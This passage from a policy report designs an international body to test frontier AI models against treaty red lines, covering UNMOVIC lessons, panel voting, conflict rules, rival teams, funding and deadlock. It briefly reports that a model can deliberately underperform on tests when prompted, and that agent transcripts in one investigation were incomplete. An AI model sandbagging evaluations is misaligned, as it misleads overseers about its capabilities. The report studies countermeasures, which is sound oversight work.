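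UNMOVIC also stopped sending information back to national intelligence agencies. Milhollin and Motz, two arms-control researchers, predicted in *Why Iraq Will Defeat Arms Inspectors* (The New York Times, 2002) that agencies would therefore have little reason to share what they knew. Early events gave their prediction some support. Weeks into the inspections, an inspector told the Los Angeles Times (*Inspectors 'Have Zilch' Thus Far*) that the team had not received the promised American intelligence. In January 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the United States had begun sharing significant information a few days earlier but was still withholding the most sensitive material.

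Even so, the new inspectors did not obviously do worse. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and neither did the Americans who searched Iraq after the March 2003 invasion.

People working under a UN contract can still have a national outlook. Jonathan Tucker, who served with UNSCOM, recalled that French and Russian inspectors tended to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt while Americans and Britons were more sceptical. Some of UNMOVIC's advisory commissioners expressed national views even though they served in a personal capacity. UNMOVIC considered this partly useful because it gave the major powers an informal way to comment.

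An elicitation body could copy most of UNMOVIC's staffing model, with a permanent core on fixed-term contracts and a roster of specialists who have trained together beforehand. Borrowing engineers from developers would be the cheapest way to get recent knowledge, but a developer can recall its engineer before an unwelcome result. Institutes that lend the body secret tests may stop unless they get something in return, so it could send every contributor the same summary of how well each test worked, without the scores of unreleased models.

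Kalkar and colleagues propose that those who set rules should not apply them. UNMOVIC had a similar separation, with one division for inspections and another for analysis. It planned to rotate people between them, but the divisions fought over the few experienced staff. An elicitation body that separated drafting from testing would probably have the same problem for years. It could let testers help with drafts, as long as nobody uses a number they proposed when testing a model.

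### Who can reach eight votes

Suppose a panel has 21 seats and needs a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, to change the standard, so any eight members can block a change. The four panels below are hypothetical. The first has six members who work for developers (four Americans and two Chinese) and 15 others (four Americans, three Chinese and eight people from elsewhere). The second replaces the six industry members with independent experts of the same nationalities. The third and fourth allow at most three members per country. The third panel's industry members are two Americans, two Chinese and two people from elsewhere.

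| Bloc | No cap, industry votes | No cap, no industry votes | Cap, industry votes | Cap, no industry votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All industry members | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All Americans | **8** | **8** | 3 | 3 |
| All Chinese | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Americans and all industry | **10** | **8** | 7 | 3 |
| Americans and Chinese | **13** | **13** | 6 | 6 |
| Americans, Chinese and all industry | **13** | **13** | **8** | 6 |
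| Everyone from elsewhere | **8** | **8** | **15** | **15** |

Blocs in bold have enough votes to block. If industry members lose their votes, the Americans can still block alone. The nationality cap prevents that, but six industry members still need only two allies to block. With both rules, even the Americans and the Chinese together are two votes short of blocking.

The last row shows the drawback of that protection. With a cap, the 15 members from elsewhere can adopt a standard over the objections of every American and Chinese member, with one vote to spare. Codex adopted the ractopamine limits over Chinese and European objections in much the same way. Requiring at least one American and one Chinese vote in favour would prevent that, but would give three people a veto. It seems better to leave the veto out of the expert panel and have governments agree in the treaty to apply what the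 panel adopts, though they may well refuse to sign on those terms.

A cap also doesn't cover alliances or employers. Three Americans could block with five members from allied countries, or with five foreigners who work at American universities. The cap should therefore apply to the country where a member works as well as to nationality.

Recusals also affect how many opponents can block a change. If three members step aside and the rule still requires 14 votes, five opponents can block it instead of eight. If the rule requires two-thirds of those voting, 12 votes out of 18 are enough to pass it and seven opponents can block it. The second rule is safer because, under the first, a developer that wanted deadlock would gain by challenging members who favoured a change.

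### From 200 people to 21 seats

Finding enough members is a separate problem. Suppose 200 people in the world have personally run serious elicitation experiments. That number and those below are also invented.

| Rule, applied in turn | Excluded | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not work for a developer | 110 | 90 |
| Owns no shares in a developer | 26 | 64 |
| Left any developer at least three years ago | 10 | 54 |
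| At most three members per country | 32 | 22 |

The last step assumes that the 54 people include 24 Americans, 14 Britons, three Chinese and 13 people from eight other countries. The cap allows only three Americans and three Britons, which leaves 22 people for 21 seats, so all but one would have to accept. If the body also excluded people whose employers need developers' permission to test models, it probably couldn't fill the panel.

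The order in which the rules are applied affects how restrictive each one looks. Of the 90 people who don't work for a developer, 18 own shares and recently left a developer, eight only own shares, and ten only left recently. The share rule excludes 26 people if it is applied first, but eight if it is applied after the cooling-off rule. Anyone deciding whether to drop a rule should look at the people whom only that rule excludes.

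Relaxing the conflict rules might not fill any more seats. If the ten people excluded only by the cooling-off rule are all American or British, dropping that rule just gives the body more candidates for six seats it could already fill. A shorter cooling-off period is still worth having if those six members would otherwise have out-of-date knowledge. But training testers in countries that have few would do more to ease the shortage. So would reserving only about half the seats for people who have run these tests and giving the rest to statisticians, security specialists and biologists.

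The share rule also needs a limit. Brundage and colleagues point out that stock indices include many AI companies, so a rule against indirect holdings could exclude people for owning an ordinary index fund. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. They would also let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under someone else's lead. An elicitation body could give similar jobs to the 36 people whom the share and cooling-off rules exclude. A member might then lead in name only while an excluded specialist does the work. To address this, Brundage and colleagues suggest having the lead sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

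### Rival teams

Good members can still miss something, so the body should have at least two teams test any model close to a red line. The teams should come from countries with different interests, because a government may hope for a low score from its own company's model and a high one from a rival's. The body should also require the teams to rerun each other's tests rather than only read the logs, because logs can be incomplete. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI that METR and Redwood Research investigated, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, according to Charnock and colleagues, because software had reset or stopped early.

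The best objection to having a rival team test a model is secrecy. The United States won't hand a Chinese team an unreleased American model with its safeguards off, and China would be just as reluctant to share its own. The rival team could instead submit its method, have the body's staff run it on the developer's premises, and receive only the scores. But much of elicitation is reading what went wrong and trying something else, so a team that can't see the model's answers will probably draw out less of what the model can do.

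A state could also refuse to admit any foreign testers. Iraq banned American inspectors for a time. UNMOVIC found that a broad mix of nationalities helped, because Iraq could not accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. If a government refused every team, the treaty could treat the model as untested and forbid its release. That would deter a company that wants foreign customers, but not a government that wants the model for its own use. UNMOVIC's first lesson was that inspections need united support from the permanent members of the Security Council. In AI, the states with the most to hide would include the United States and China, which are both permanent members.

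### Counting the strongest result

When two teams get different scores, the body should count the strongest result that another team can reproduce within the agreed budget. Averaging the scores would let a weak test hide a strong one and reward the team that tried less. The rule also helps when a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model can do this when prompted.

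The rule has a statistical flaw, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. Take a model that truly solves 36% of tasks, under a treaty that forbids release at 40%. If a team tests it on 100 randomly chosen tasks, it will score 40% or more about 23% of the time. If five teams each use their own 100 tasks, the chance that at least one reaches 40% is

$$1 - 0.77^5 \approx 73\%$$

The remedy is to have a second team run the winning method on fresh tasks, and to count only that team's score. This cuts the chance of a wrongful ban to about 17% with 100 fresh tasks, and to well under 1% with 1,000. The second team should register its plan before the run, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits, so that it can't adjust the method afterwards. Getting enough fresh tasks would be hard, since AISI's whole hacking suite has only 71.

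Another objection is that some methods are too dangerous to publish. The body can still confirm the result by giving the method to one other team in confidence. Everyone else would then have to trust two teams, so at least one of them should come from a state with no reason to want that result.

The rule still needs a budget, because a rival government could otherwise spend a fortune on each task to get a competitor's product banned. The strongest result should count only if the attacker named in the treaty could have afforded it. The rule would therefore end arguments over prompts and scaffolds, but not over whether the budget should be four or five times the default.

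### Published dissents

A panel that sets a token budget at four times the default should say how many members wanted ten times. The British-led scientific report on advanced AI set a modest precedent in 2024. Pouget and colleagues note that Ireland's representative on its expert panel published a brief dissent calling the report's general tone "excessively negative". A dissent about a token budget would be more useful, because other governments could adopt the stricter figure at home.

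Named dissents could expose members to punishment by their governments or future employers. Members from some countries might never dissent, and readers could mistake their silence for agreement. Dissents also give a developer arguments for challenging a ban in court. The body could publish each member's preferred budget and reasons immediately but withhold the member's name until their term ends. Until then, outsiders couldn't compare members' votes with their financial ties, as researchers have done at the FDA.

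### Computers and money

The body needs its own computing budget, so that nobody else decides how long its tests run. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, a single run through 1,000 tasks would cost about $10,000. If five developers each released a model every two months, the body would test 30 models a year for about $300,000. Raising the token limit tenfold might bring that to $3 million. Exploring methods and investigating surprises would cost more. In the OpenAI investigation, which covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, the AI-assisted analysis alone cost roughly $400,000, according to Charnock and colleagues.

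These sums are small by the industry's standards, but funding alone would not give the body access to unreleased models. Running such models on the body's own computers would create an obvious target for spies, while leaving them with the developers would let a developer slow the tests down. Leaving them with the developers is probably less risky, provided that the treaty guarantees the body a set amount of computing power and, whenever a developer fails to supply it, extends the deadline and keeps the model off the market in the meantime.

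For general funding, a fixed share of revenue is better than donations. The Iraqi oil money meant UNSCOM didn't have to ask for donations, and American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews under a 1992 law. A levy on AI developers would spread the cost and prevent any single company from withdrawing its support. But most of the money would come from companies in two countries, and either government could stop the payments. Even the oil arrangement had to be renewed by the Security Council every six months. The treaty could fix the rate for several years and require a reserve, which would fund the body during a dispute but not if the United States left permanently.

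### When the panel deadlocks

A two-thirds rule makes deadlock likely, and who gains from it depends on the default. If the old standard stays in force, eight members can keep it indefinitely while tokens get cheaper and the test falls further behind real attackers. Developers and their governments would then only need to prevent agreement to keep the outdated test.

Forbidding all releases until the panel agrees would reverse the incentive, but eight members could then block every release, and a state whose companies were behind might welcome that. No government with a large AI industry would sign a treaty with that default.

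The body could avoid both problems by setting the budget in money. Each attempt would get as many tokens as a fixed sum buys, so the token budget would double without a vote when the price halved. In the invented treaty from the start of this report, the model scored 38.8% at four times the default budget. At eight times it would score about 44%, and the treaty would forbid its release. Anyone who wanted a lower budget would need 14 votes instead of eight. Developers set their own token prices and could keep them high, so the body should instead use the cost of running a model that anyone can download. This adjustment would not account for improvements in method, which the panel would still have to adopt by vote.

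If governments haven't accepted or returned the experts' draft within, say, 90 days, it should by default apply provisionally for a year. Many governments would object that this lets unelected experts make law and would ask for a right to opt out. But if a developer's home country could opt out, the developer could escape the stricter test just when it mattered.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a body that would dissolve by default if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years. That clause is sensible for a voluntary project, but in a treaty on red lines it would let reluctant states close the body by staying away.
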